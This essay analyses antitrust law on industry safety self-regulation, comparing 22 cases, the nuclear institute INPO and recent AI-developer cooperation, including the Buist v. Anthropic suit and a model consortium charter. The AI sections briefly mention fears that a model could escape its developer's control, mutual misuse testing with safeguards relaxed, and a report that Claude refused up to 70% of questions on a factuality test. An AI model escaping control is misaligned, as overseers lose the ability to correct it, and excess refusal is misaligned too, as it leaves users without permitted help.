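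This reasoning depends on buyers being able to choose another kind of phone. Apple's restrictions let them choose between a more secure phone and a more open one, but they would have lost that choice if every phone maker had agreed to the same restrictions. The ladder makers have the same problem. A single maker that refuses to sell weak ladders is competing on safety, and customers can buy from it for that reason. When makers with 90% of sales agree to refuse, safety is no longer a reason to prefer one of them to another. Their best argument is still that the test gives buyers information they could not get for themselves.

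### How judges spot a pretext

Judges can rarely find out directly whether a stated reason is the real one, so they infer it from the rule, the record and the members' own words.

Courts look first at whether the people who wrote the rule profit from it. The engineers' ban on competitive bidding could work only by keeping engineers' fees up. Profit alone is weak evidence against the safety reason, because a good safety standard may also make money for the people who wrote it by winning buyers' trust. It carries more weight when the money comes from buyers who have lost a choice.

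A rule is also suspicious when it pursues safety indirectly. The bidding ban did not require engineers to do any extra tests. Valentine criticized the x-ray rule on the same grounds, since it was defended as protecting the quality of dentistry by making it harder for customers to control its cost. The strength test in the ladder code is less suspect because it directly measures the weakness that hurts people.

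A missing technical record is harder to excuse. The Indiana dentists' experts testified that x-rays alone are generally not enough for a diagnosis, but the dentists had no cases in which relying on them had caused an insurer to make a mistake. The North Carolina dentists who drove out the teeth whiteners were in a similar position, since few of their complaints to the state board mentioned harm to customers. The ladder makers would need accident reports that predate their code and some basis for choosing four times the rated load rather than three.

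Uneven application counts against a rule because a real danger would also exist in the cases members find convenient to exempt. The engineers' rule had this problem, since it made exceptions for some research projects and for foreign work. Stevens pointed out that it was also too uniform, because it covered simple and complicated projects alike and gave experienced clients the same protection as novices. Pitofsky suggested that records of past decisions can help an association by showing that it has acted consistently on its stated motive.

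Internal documents do not always decide a case. In 1974, a dental association official who later helped found the Indiana federation said in a speech about the x-ray policy, "The name of the game is money." He also described an "economic war" in which the profession's survival was at stake. The federation called itself a union because it believed the label would protect it from antitrust law. The U.S. Supreme Court put the speech in a footnote and based its decision on other grounds. In the chiropractors' case, embarrassing documents did not persuade the judge that the doctors were insincere.

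Signs of pretext therefore decide fewer cases than one might expect. Stevens never said the engineers were lying. The American carmakers bound by the 1969 smog decree also had a public-spirited purpose for their joint work, but the government still sued them. Signs of pretext matter more when a case is close, and when the association asks a judge to trust its account of a technical danger that the judge can't assess.

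### Who should weigh lives against prices

Suppose the ladder code costs buyers an extra $10 on each of nine million ladders a year, or $90 million in total, and prevents ten deaths. Federal transport officials have in recent years valued preventing one death at roughly $13 million, so by their method the code's safety benefit would be $130 million. A regulator could adopt the code on those figures, but a judge who follows the engineers' case cannot use them, because the $130 million is not a benefit to competition.

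Many people will find that result strange. Justice Harry Blackmun came close to saying so in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*. He agreed that the bidding ban was illegal, but he doubted that the majority had left "enough elbowroom" for professions if an ethical rule could pass only by promoting competition. He noted that the Court had sometimes been more lenient even with ordinary businesses, such as in the grain traders' case and a 1933 decision that let coal producers sell through a joint agency during the Depression. Only Justice William Rehnquist joined his opinion.

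The argument on the other side is mostly about who supplies the numbers. If the code prevents five deaths a year instead of ten, its benefit is $65 million, which is less than its cost. The makers have the accident data and also get the $90 million. A jury would have to choose between their expert and the hardware chain's, with no agency to check either. A legislature or regulator can order its own tests and change the rule later, and voters can remove the people who got it wrong. Valentine's objection was about authority, and Valentine thought the Court was right to be sceptical of private groups that replace Congress's choice of competition with their own social policy.

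I find the argument about numbers more persuasive than the one about authority, because Congress has never said that safety is irrelevant. But it supports being careful with the makers' evidence, and it is weaker where an independent body has produced the figures. It also assumes that a regulator will act. If officials take five years to ban weak ladders, then on the first set of figures fifty people die in that time, and the law gives the makers no defence if they act sooner.

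American enforcers have recently taken the strict view. In November 2024 Texas and ten other states sued the investment firms BlackRock, State Street and Vanguard, alleging that they had used their shares in competing coal companies to make those companies produce less, partly in the name of cutting carbon emissions. In May 2025 the Justice Department and the FTC filed a statement supporting the states. They argued that cutting emissions did not excuse this conduct, just as airlines could not defend price-fixing by pointing out that fewer flights meant lower emissions. That August the judge allowed most of the case to proceed. The investors denied any agreement to cut output, so the ruling did not test an environmental defence on evidence.

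Courts have been more willing to allow for security concerns when writing an order than when deciding who wins. In July 2025 the Ninth Circuit upheld a jury verdict against Google over its app store for Android phones, along with an order that opened the store to competitors. The order let Google screen rival stores for security, but if challenged, Google would have to prove that its requirements were strictly necessary and narrowly tailored. The two sides later asked the judge to change the order. An association of rivals could hardly expect an easier standard than Google, which was a single company defending contracts with phone makers and app developers.

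## The cases side by side

The steel companies that voted down plastic conduit had some science on their side and lost. The Chicago grain traders offered no safety reason at all and won. The table below compares 22 of the cases told so far, in the hope of showing which features of a body tend to go with which result. The marks follow these rules:

- *Binding.* Yes if members promised to follow the rule, or if firms faced a fine, an expulsion, an agreed refusal to deal, or a law that copied the rule. No for advice, statistics, and seals that buyers could ignore.
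- *Price or output.* Yes if members limited prices, quantities, terms of sale or the improvement of their products, either on the face of the rule or by a court's finding. A minimum quality standard gets a No, even if it keeps out cheap products.
- *Entry.* Yes if the body could keep a firm from customers, supplies or facilities that it needed, or make them much more expensive.
- *Public review.* Yes if officials examined the particular decision and could change it. Clearance by an antitrust agency does not count, because that is an outcome.
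- *Safety reason.* Yes if technical evidence backed a reason of health, safety or the environment. No if the body gave such a reason and the court found too little evidence for it or refused to consider it. None if the body relied on something else.

| Case | Year | Binding | Price or output | Entry | Public review | Safety reason | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardwood producers' reports | 1921 | No | Yes | No | No | None | Judgment against |
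| Sugar refiners' code | 1936 | Yes | Yes | No | No | None | Judgment against |
| Dress designers' boycott | 1941 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | None | Judgment against |
| Associated Press by-laws | 1945 | Yes | No | Yes | No | None | Judgment against |
| Engineers' ban on bidding | 1978 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Judgment against |
| Broadcasters' advertising code | 1982 | Yes | Yes | No | No | None | Decree |
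| Boiler-code letter | 1982 | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | Judgment against |
| Indiana dentists' x-ray ban | 1986 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Judgment against |
| Vote on plastic conduit | 1988 | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | Judgment against |
| Doctors' boycott of chiropractors | 1990 | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | Judgment against |
| Dental board's letters to teeth whiteners | 2015 | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | Judgment against |
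| German carmakers' emissions pact | 2021 | Yes | Yes | No | No | None | Agency decision against |
| Chicago grain traders' rule | 1918 | Yes | Yes | No | No | None | Dismissal |
| Maple flooring statistics | 1925 | No | No | No | No | None | Judgment for |
| Raisin growers' committees | 1943 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | None | Judgment for |
| American Petroleum Institute's monogram | 1988 | No | No | No | No | None | Judgment for |
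| Eye doctors' statement | 1989 | No | No | No | No | Yes | Judgment for |
| Warnings before violent programmes | 1994 | No | No | No | No | None | Clearance |
| Washing-machine agreement | 1999 | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Clearance |
| California dentists' advertising rules | 2000 | Yes | No | No | No | None | Dismissal |
| Hospital's training rule for caesareans | 2001 | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | Judgment for |
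| Gas association's seal | 1961 | Alleged | No | Alleged | No | Untested | Unresolved |

### What the counts suggest

Excluding the gas association, 12 bodies lost and nine won. All 12 losers had a Yes for price or output, or for entry, and the dress designers had a Yes for both. The six bodies without a Yes for either all won.

Neither feature always led to condemnation. Seven of the nine bodies that limited price or output lost, and so did six of the seven that controlled entry. Of the three that survived, the grain traders had a rule that covered a small part of the trade, and the raisin plan had a state commission's approval. According to Carrier, the hospital had 100% of its local market and its rule kept family doctors out, but the court thought better care made up for this.

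Binding enforcement seems to matter mostly because a price limit or an exclusion rarely works without it. Eleven of the 16 bodies that had binding enforcement lost, while only one of the five without it did, the hardwood producers. But the washing-machine makers and the California dentists bound their members without limiting price or controlling entry, and both won. Rule, the antitrust official who preferred performance standards, saw a good use for binding minimum standards where buyers cannot judge quality and a mistake could be disastrous, as with salmonella or commuter airliner crashes.

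A supported safety reason helped less than its record suggests. Three of the four bodies that had one won, but two of them, the eye doctors and the washing-machine makers, also had a No for both price and entry, so they might have won anyway. The third winner, the hospital, has the same marks as the steel companies in the conduit vote, which lost. The steel companies had packed the meeting, but the table has no column for how a body reached its decision. In such a column, the boiler-code letter and the Associated Press's local vetoes would also get bad marks.

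The table omits market share because it hardly separates winners from losers in these cases, as the lumber cases and the washing-machine agreement show. A raw share can also mislead. Valentine pointed out that the fire association's power came from its code, regardless of who its members were. But nearly every body in the table had power of some kind, so the table can't show what happens to those without it. Carrier counted 215 cases that failed for lack of proven harm, and the courts found no market power in 98 of them.

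Some of the marks are debatable, and the main result depends on the one for the x-ray ban. The ban gets a Yes for price or output because the dentists withheld part of the service that insurers wanted. Someone who saw it as a paperwork rule would mark it No, and then a body with neither feature would have lost. The washing-machine agreement could be marked Yes, since it raised purchase prices. The marks for the lumber cases have a worse problem, because they partly repeat the verdicts. Both associations circulated prices and output, but they get different marks because the Court inferred an agreement in only one of the cases.

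### Four pairs

The gas utilities' alleged refusal to supply gas to anyone without the seal is supposed to separate the gas association's case from the petroleum institute's. But Radiant, the burner maker, also accused its competitors of influencing the tests, and the rod maker had dropped a similar charge. The rod maker's case ended in a judgment on evidence, whereas nobody had yet tested Radiant's claims. In *Radiant Burners, Inc. v. American Gas Association* (1962), the suit was back in the trial court, against a long list of gas companies and stove makers. Lawyers remember that stage for a dispute over whether a corporation can keep its lawyers' advice secret, which has no bearing on the burner. Together, the cases show that an agreed refusal to deal can keep a complaint from being dismissed, but not that the refusal would have led to a judgment against the association.

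*Schachar* and *Wilk* are a better match. The same appeals court decided both within a year, and both concerned medical associations that had called a treatment unproven. But the American Medical Association both bound its members and cut off a rival profession, while the eye doctors' academy did neither. The safety evidence also differed, since the case against chiropractic had weakened during the boycott. Comparing the two cases isolates the effect of enforcement against outsiders fairly well, but it is little help in judging an association that only disciplines its own members.

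The Justice Department distinguished the two television codes on the ground that only the broadcasters had manipulated the supply of commercial time. Enforcement could explain the difference nearly as well, since only the broadcasters bound their stations. Congress had also invited the warnings but not the advertising limits. A cleaner comparison is within the broadcasters' case, between the two-product rule that Judge Greene condemned without a trial and the cap on minutes that he sent to trial. The stations, the code and the judge were the same for both, so the different treatment depended on how sure he was of each rule's effect on demand and price.

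The European Commission judged both the washing-machine makers' minimum standard and the German carmakers' maximum, which both concerned pollution. But the washing-machine makers asked for an exemption, whereas the carmakers' arrangement came to light when Daimler reported it. The Commission also measured the effects of only the first agreement. The carmakers' case again contains a comparison of its own, because the Commission accepted the common filler neck that came out of the same meetings, and that comparison doesn't depend on how open the companies were.

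### Why the table exaggerates

Fourteen of these 22 disputes reached the U.S. Supreme Court, which takes few cases and tends to take difficult ones. The rest are included because they illustrate a point. This selection helps explain why 57% of the resolved cases ended badly for the body, while defendants won nearly all the judgments that Carrier collected. Neither figure estimates a new association's odds. Carrier counted only rule-of-reason rulings, which leaves out restraints that courts condemned per se.

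The table includes only one consent decree. It omits the American carmakers' smog decree, which would have added another loss based on allegations that no court tested.

Eight of the cases predate the late 1970s, when the Supreme Court began to cut back the per se rule, and a modern court might well require more proof from the Associated Press's opponents. But the pattern holds without those eight cases. Among the later ones, eight of the nine bodies that limited price or output or controlled entry lost, and all five of the others won.

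A larger problem is that most self-regulatory bodies never face a lawsuit. Suppose 100 industries have a binding safety body that controls entry, and outsiders sue ten of them and win seven cases. A table of lawsuits would show a failure rate of 70%, though 93 of the bodies would still be running. The table could also understate failures, because when a body quietly holds back improvements, its victims may not notice.

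### The nuclear institute

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is the most instructive of the bodies that seem never to have faced an antitrust suit. The American nuclear industry founded it in December 1979, after a reactor partially melted down at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Every company licensed to build or run a commercial U.S. nuclear plant has belonged to it continuously. It has 22 members and a budget of about $110 million, mostly from their dues, according to the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*. The report comes from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, and includes a chapter by INPO.

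INPO or its international partner inspects each plant about every two years against standards that often exceed legal requirements. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which studied INPO in 2010 as a possible model for the oil industry, described teams of about 20. A third were permanent inspectors, and the rest were on loan from the industry, but never from the utility being inspected. The team spent two weeks at the plant, and INPO then graded it from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year INPO's president showed every plant's grade to all the chief executives in a closed room, where anyone whose plant had a 4 had to explain it.

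INPO can suspend a member, but GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), an audit for Congress, pointed out that INPO has no legal authority over the utilities. Its power over them comes partly from insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer owned by the industry, charges less for plants with good grades. It also requires a plant's owner to belong to INPO or prove that it has equally strict oversight. When the oil spill commission wrote its report, no owner had tried to prove this, and the commission expected the insurer's board to discuss soon dropping any owner that left INPO.

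The institute used its influence in the 1980s, after its inspectors found workers asleep on the job at Peach Bottom, a Philadelphia Electric plant. The NRC ordered a shutdown, and a panel that INPO convened condemned the company's restart plan. Several of the company's top executives lost their jobs.

INPO has close ties to the NRC, but they don't amount to supervision. The two coordinate under agreements that GAO found were not legally binding. NRC inspectors had to read INPO's reports but were not to base regulatory action on them, let alone approve or change them. Over two years, the NRC held back about 12 of its own safety notices because INPO had already warned the industry, though INPO's warnings were not public. The NRC also accepts the accreditation of training programmes by a board that INPO's academy supports.

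By the table's rules, INPO is binding, controls entry through insurance, has a well-supported safety reason and has no public review. The packed conduit meeting and the hospital share these features, yet one lost and the other won. Several things may explain why no court has had to decide which of them INPO resembles.

INPO's members were hardly rivals at first. Most utilities sold power in their own territory at rates that regulators set, and *Antitrust and electric utility regulation* (Dym and Sussman, 1983) reported that triple-damage suits between them had long been "virtually unknown". This lack of rivalry is now a weaker explanation for why INPO survives antitrust law, since INPO acknowledges that some members compete. It tells them not to exchange power-market data or use its information for competitive advantage.

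INPO's members also gain by producing more. A safe plant shuts down less often, and the median American plant now runs at over 93% of its capacity. An electricity buyer would struggle to show that INPO cut output. INPO has had no obvious plaintiff among suppliers either, because every operator belonged to it and none had lost its insurance for leaving.

Secrecy may also have helped INPO avoid an antitrust suit. INPO keeps its plant reports from the public and asks members to avoid using its documents in litigation, so an outsider with a grievance would have little to put in a complaint. The absence of a suit is therefore weak evidence that INPO is lawful, though it shows that a strict body can operate for more than 45 years without being sued.

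Nuclear companies have sought antitrust clearance for other joint projects. The Department of Justice (1992) cleared a venture in which 16 utilities supported the design of standard reactors, and it later cleared a plan by seven operators of similar plants to share staff, parts and best practices. Neither clearance covered INPO. The oil spill commission reported that oil executives would want assurances that a safety institute of their own could not be grounds for an antitrust claim.

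That commission also had a low opinion of the American Petroleum Institute, one of the clear winners in the table. An industry representative told it that the institute's safety proposals increasingly expressed the "lowest common denominator", a standard that almost every operator could already meet. The monogram in the 1988 case was for equipment, not drilling safety, but the contrast with INPO is still a reason to read the outcome column with care, since a body can be legally secure because it asks for very little.

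INPO has lacked a plaintiff, but a reactor startup may soon become one. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, reports that several startups are reluctant to join. Of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors, only one belonged to INPO's programme for suppliers in April 2026. An adviser to one of the others, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit, partly because INPO built its model around large plants. Insurers use INPO's standards to decide whether to cover a reactor and at what price. If an insurer refused to cover a startup because it had not joined INPO, the startup could argue that its established competitors control both INPO and the insurer.

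## How current AI safety cooperation stands in law

Nuclear operators cooperated on safety for more than 45 years, apparently without facing an antitrust suit. The leading AI developers were sued under antitrust law on 18 September 2026, six days after their chiefs publicly agreed that the industry should slow down. Several of them had by then worked together on safety for three years, and that work had brought no lawsuit.

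### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. The Forum is a nonprofit that publishes research and recommended practices on the safety of the most advanced models. The founders required new members to develop and deploy frontier models, meaning large models more capable than the best already in existence. New members also had to show a strong commitment to safety and be willing to contribute to joint projects.

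The first condition keeps out nearly every startup, and the second lets members judge a rival's attitude. Neither matters much as long as the Forum publishes its work and developers can sell models without belonging. A firm the Forum turned away would have a weak case under *Northwest Wholesale Stationers*. Its case would be stronger if insurers or big customers began to require membership, as the nuclear industry's insurer does.

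Five days before the Forum launched, seven AI companies, including all four of its founders, promised the White House that they would share information about managing AI risks. The promise is evidence of an innocent purpose, but it does not give the Forum immunity, just as officials' encouragement did not protect the oil companies in *Socony-Vacuum*.

In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about flaws in models or their safeguards, threats such as attempts to break into or misuse a model, and "capabilities of concern", meaning abilities that could help someone cause large-scale harm. The first two kinds of information resemble the warnings about computer attacks that the antitrust agencies welcomed in 2014. Sharing the third carries more antitrust risk because it may reveal how good an unreleased model is.

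The members' work against distillation is harder to classify under antitrust law. Distillation copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, which is much cheaper than developing those abilities from scratch. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of drawing more than 16 million exchanges from its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Bloomberg News reported in April that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun using the Forum to share information about distillation attempts, but that doubts about antitrust law limited how much they shared.

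Here the developers suspected of copying are competitors, and some customers want their cheaper models. If OpenAI describes the pattern of a copying campaign and Google then looks for it among its own users, each company is still protecting its own service. If the companies promised one another to cut off a named developer, they would have to defend a group boycott. They could reply that a developer has no right to accounts it opened by fraud, which is a good defense, but it would not cover any honest accounts they also cut off.

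The antitrust exemption for sharing information about cyberattacks may not help AI developers. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 excludes conduct that solely violates consumer terms of service, and a company that pays for access to a model and trains its own on the answers may have done no more than that. Using fake identities makes the conduct look more like an attack, but courts have rarely had to decide what counts as one.

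### Testing one another's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's released models, with some safeguards relaxed, and published the results that August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated more readily with simulated misuse than Claude models did, while OpenAI's o3 did as well as Claude or better on most measures. OpenAI found that Claude refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of how often models invent facts. OpenAI's own models refused far less often and got more answers wrong.

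This mutual testing is probably the legally safest cooperation between AI rivals so far. The companies did make an agreement, since each had to give the other access to its models, but they agreed only to run tests on models already on sale. Neither promised to repair, delay or withdraw anything, and customers could read the results. A plaintiff would struggle to show harm, and the companies could say they had given buyers a comparison that buyers could not easily have made themselves.

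### The statements of September 2026

In an essay published on 12 September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, urged the whole industry to cooperate on slowing down. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that he said AI agents might be able to shut down the internet in as little as six months. He also saw the legal problem, and *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) quotes him as writing that it would help if the government mediated talks between the developers "or at least" enabled them. Officials would not have to take part, but they would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

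The same day, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind each publicly agreed with his proposals.

Altman added a qualification two days after the essay, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). He welcomed a federal framework with consistent safety requirements, but wrote that OpenAI could start without a new law or an antitrust exemption. The next day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of policy, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

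The order of these statements matters because the plaintiffs use it to show what the companies knew. One chief executive had said in public that some conversations needed permission. Another then said that his company would start without it, and a colleague said that it already had. But Altman and Amodei may have meant different conversations. Altman's sentence ends with "the work of providing this confidence", which could describe shared tests and safety evidence as easily as a shared speed limit. If he meant tests and evidence, he was giving an ordinary legal opinion, and *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* gives him some support. Its author, Evan Miller, a practising lawyer, argues that existing procedures leave developers more room for joint safety work than the dispute over a waiver suggests.

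### Buist v. Anthropic

Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in the federal court for the Northern District of California. According to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*, the plaintiffs live in Florida and California and hope to represent paying subscribers across the country. They allege that the four companies agreed to improve their competing products more slowly, in violation of section 1 of the Sherman Act. They want triple damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

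Their theory of harm is that a subscription is worth less if the product improves more slowly. They argue that an agreement among the main rivals that progress "should be slower than competition would otherwise produce" is anticompetitive in itself. They object to what they call a "shortcut", in which the companies "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", but not to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption.

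Stan reports that the complaint draws its facts from executives' public statements and press reports, and cites no leaked emails, minutes or confidential witnesses. It describes the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". It treats Amodei's remark about a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and their decision to go ahead as proof of intent. It also cites a July statement, signed by senior employees of several developers, that acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

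| What the plaintiffs allege | What the public statements show | What the plaintiffs have yet to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's essay was an offer | He urged rivals to slow down together and said some talks needed a waiver | That Anthropic was offering to bind itself without one |
| Three rivals accepted on 12 September | Altman, Musk and Hassabis agreed with his proposals | That they promised to do anything |
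| The companies were already coordinating | OpenAI had worked with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks | That the work concerned the pace of development |
| The companies knew the risk | Amodei raised antitrust law, and Altman said OpenAI need not wait | That both meant the same kind of cooperation |
| Subscribers get less for their money | Nothing yet | That some company held back an improvement, and what the delay cost |

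The evidence is stronger against some of the four defendants than others. Lehane named Anthropic and Google DeepMind but not SpaceXAI, so the case against SpaceXAI seems to depend mostly on Musk's public support for the essay.

The complaint does not allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake. Nick Rowley, the plaintiffs' lead lawyer, even told reporters that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between the companies controlled its safety. The engineers' case suggests that if the plaintiffs prove an agreement to slow down, a sincere fear of the consequences is no defence, so they do not need to argue about motive. Disputing the companies' sincerity would help them only if the judge decided that safety could count as a justification.

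No ruling or defence brief had been reported by early December 2026. Defendants in federal court normally have three weeks to respond to a complaint, or 60 days if they agree to skip formal delivery of the papers, and judges often allow more time in large cases.

### The companies' likely defences

The companies' best defence is that they never agreed on anything. Since a 2007 decision about telephone companies, the Supreme Court has required an antitrust plaintiff to allege facts that make an agreement plausible, not just facts consistent with one. In 2015 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, applied this rule strictly in a suit against guitar makers that had adopted similar minimum advertised prices while attending the same trade meetings. The court upheld the dismissal of the suit because firms can attend meetings and hear strategies recommended without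 promising to follow them.

But the guitar makers had not announced that they agreed with one another. The plaintiffs' best precedent is probably *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939). The manager of a chain of Texas cinemas wrote to eight film distributors and asked them to impose the same restrictions on competing cinemas. Each distributor could see from the letter that the other seven had received it. They largely went along, and the Supreme Court held that they had conspired, even without proof that they had spoken to one another. It was enough that each distributor knew the plan depended on the others and took part. An essay that asks every leading AI developer to slow down, and that those developers endorse within a day, looks rather like that letter.

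But the distributors had changed their contracts. The plaintiffs in *Buist* sued six days after the essay, when there had hardly been time for anyone to slow down model development. They don't need to prove a completed slowdown, because the agreement itself is the offence. Without a slowdown, though, they can infer the agreement only from the executives' words.

Public remarks can get a suit past the first stage without winning it, as a dispute over airline baggage fees shows. In October 2008 the chief executive of AirTran told investors that the airline would like to charge for a first checked bag but preferred to follow a competitor. Delta announced a $15 fee two weeks later, and AirTran matched it within days. Passengers sued both airlines, and the judge let the case proceed in 2010. In 2017, after the evidence showed that Delta had its own reasons for the fee, the judge ruled for the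 airlines, and an appeals court agreed. Getting past the first stage would still matter in *Buist*, because the plaintiffs could then demand the emails and meeting notes they now lack.

The companies can also argue that they were asking for government action. Competitors may lobby together, and the railroads' publicity campaign against truckers was lawful even though it misled people. A joint request for regulation or a waiver therefore cannot be the violation. The plaintiffs concede this and rely instead on the alleged agreement between the companies. They may still be able to use the requests as evidence, since the Supreme Court said in 1965 that a judge may admit proof of lobbying if it helps show the purpose of other conduct. The companies would answer that people who ask for permission usually intend to wait for it, an argument that suits Anthropic better than OpenAI.

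The subscribers buy directly from the companies, so the rule against indirect buyers does not stop them from seeking damages, but they still need to put a figure on their loss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pact delays a better model by two months, and that subscribers meanwhile pay $20 a month for a model that would have sold for $17 if the better one had been available. Each loses $6 and could recover triple that, $18, so ten million subscribers could recover $180 million. An expert would have to say when the better model would have appeared and what the old one would then have been worth, and a court would probably throw out the figure if it were a guess. An injunction is easier to get in this respect, because the plaintiff has to show only a threatened loss.

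OpenAI's terms for American consumers have required arbitration of most disputes and ruled out class actions. Those terms may shrink a plaintiff class by keeping ChatGPT subscribers out of court, but a Claude subscriber who never accepted them could try to hold OpenAI liable for a joint violation.

If the court has to decide which level of scrutiny applies, the plaintiffs will call the pact an output restriction and ask for the per se rule. The companies will say that judges have no experience with safety slowdowns and should give this one a full review under the rule of reason. The European decision against the German carmakers is the nearest precedent for treating a promise to hold back a technology as a cartel, but it doesn't bind an American court, and the carmakers had admitted what they agreed on.

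### What officials have said

In February 2026 the FTC and the Justice Department opened a joint inquiry into replacing the collaboration guidelines they had withdrawn in December 2024, with comments due by 24 April. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said the previous administration had acted "entirely out of spite and resentment". Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said collaborations that help competition were "not only permissible but also encouraged". The agencies asked about information sharing, pricing algorithms, joint licensing and cooperation over labour. No replacement had been reported by early December.

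Restoring the 2000 guidelines would help some AI cooperation more than others. In them, the agencies set the 20% threshold and also promised not to normally challenge a collaboration for slowing research if at least three other independent efforts could do comparable work. In March 2026 Ryan Baasch, a White House economic adviser, counted "at least five frontier AI labs", according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). A pact among four of five would leave one outsider, two fewer than the promise required. Counting Meta or the Chinese developers might satisfy it. But the promise never covered plainly harmful agreements, so it would do more for a joint testing project than for a joint slowdown.

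Baasch was arguing that enforcers should be wary of intervening in AI because the companies were already competing hard. He called it a blessing that one company's model overtook another's every week. The subscribers in *Buist* could quote him, since they accuse the companies of agreeing to calm that weekly race. Assefi was more guarded in April. According to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026), he wanted America to be "a giant in the AI space", but also to make sure that companies didn't break the rules on sharing information and collaborating.

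Ferguson responded to the calls for an exemption on 15 September, the day Lehane confirmed OpenAI's talks. He said he was giving a personal opinion, did not name Anthropic, and noted that the president would set AI policy. He said that when companies ask Washington for "a host of regulations and an antitrust exemption" at the same time, "all of my alarm bells go off". He thought the regulations would protect established firms from newcomers, and that the exemption made the request even more suspicious.

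His argument has some force because large developers can meet a costly safety rule more easily than small ones can. But it applies to the two requests together and is weaker against a waiver that only lets companies talk. Godoy reported his remarks as the first public sign of the Trump administration's view. He was discussing the request for an exemption and did not accuse anyone of having already broken the law.

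The administration has not sounded more receptive since. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown. That is much wider than the "narrow waiver" in Amodei's essay, and much of the disagreement depends on which one the companies want. An exemption for conversations about danger would leave every developer free to release what it likes, whereas an exemption for an agreed slowdown would remove the main restraint on the companies' power to limit what customers can buy.

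President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy". On 19 September he said he would form an AI task force and appoint an "AI czar". Outside government, Hanley and Rao (2026) also called the request for an exemption a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, though they wanted the safety talks to go ahead under some structure.

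### Proposals in Congress

Only Congress can protect the companies fully from suits like *Buist*, because the agencies cannot waive a customer's right to sue. Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, proposed a bill on AI cooperation and antitrust in July 2026. In September, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported a separate attempt to attach an exemption to defence legislation. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, told a Senate hearing that there was "no world" in which he would agree to exempt such powerful companies, because they could use an exemption to collude.

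The complaint in *Buist* points out that Congress had enacted no exemption when the companies made their statements, and that no agency had ordered them to cooperate. A bill that has not passed gives the companies no defence, and one that did pass would normally apply only to later conduct. The suit over September's statements would therefore continue unless Congress made the exemption retroactive.

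## Designing an AI safety consortium to withstand a challenge

Congress may never pass an exemption, so developers who want to cooperate on safety need a design that can survive current law. Suppose that five developers make 90% of US sales of the most capable AI models and want to form a consortium because they fear that a model will help somebody make a biological weapon or will escape its developer's control. With 90% of sales, they can hardly argue that they lack market power. They will have to stop a plaintiff from showing that the consortium harms competition, or offer a justification that a court will recognize.

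### A model charter

A cautious lawyer might draft these clauses for them:

1. *Enforcement.* The consortium publishes each member's test results, and fines members only for failing to test or report. No member will ask a supplier, customer or insurer to refuse business to anyone.
2. *Rules.* A standard sets a minimum result on a published test. Each member decides for itself what to build, when to release it and what to charge.
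3. *Information.* Members report incidents to the consortium's staff, who pass on what other firms need to prevent harm. Staff never pass on prices, budgets, release dates or general test scores of unreleased models.
4. *Admission and voting.* Any developer may join for a fee that reflects the cost of serving it, and anyone may use the standards for free. Developers hold at most a third of the votes.
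5. *Public oversight.* Officials receive every agenda, draft and set of minutes. The consortium asks the Justice Department for a business review letter before it starts work and before any major change.
6. *Technical record.* Staff publish the evidence for a standard before the vote. Each standard lapses after a year unless the consortium renews it on current evidence.

A plaintiff would find little to attack in this charter, but every clause gives up something that would make the consortium more effective.

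The enforcement clause relies on publicity, which the Seventh Circuit protected in the eye doctors' case. A fine for hiding an incident is fairly safe too, because it doesn't limit what the member can sell. Fining a member for releasing a model that failed a test would be riskier. Persuading cloud companies to stop renting computers to a developer that won't join would be much riskier, because it would repeat the dress designers' boycott. But publicity may be too weak. For example, a developer that expects to earn $500 million by releasing a model before it is ready, and to lose $50 million of business when the consortium publishes the failing result, will release the model. Publicity works best when the customers are the people in danger, and the victims of a biological attack may not be the developer's customers.

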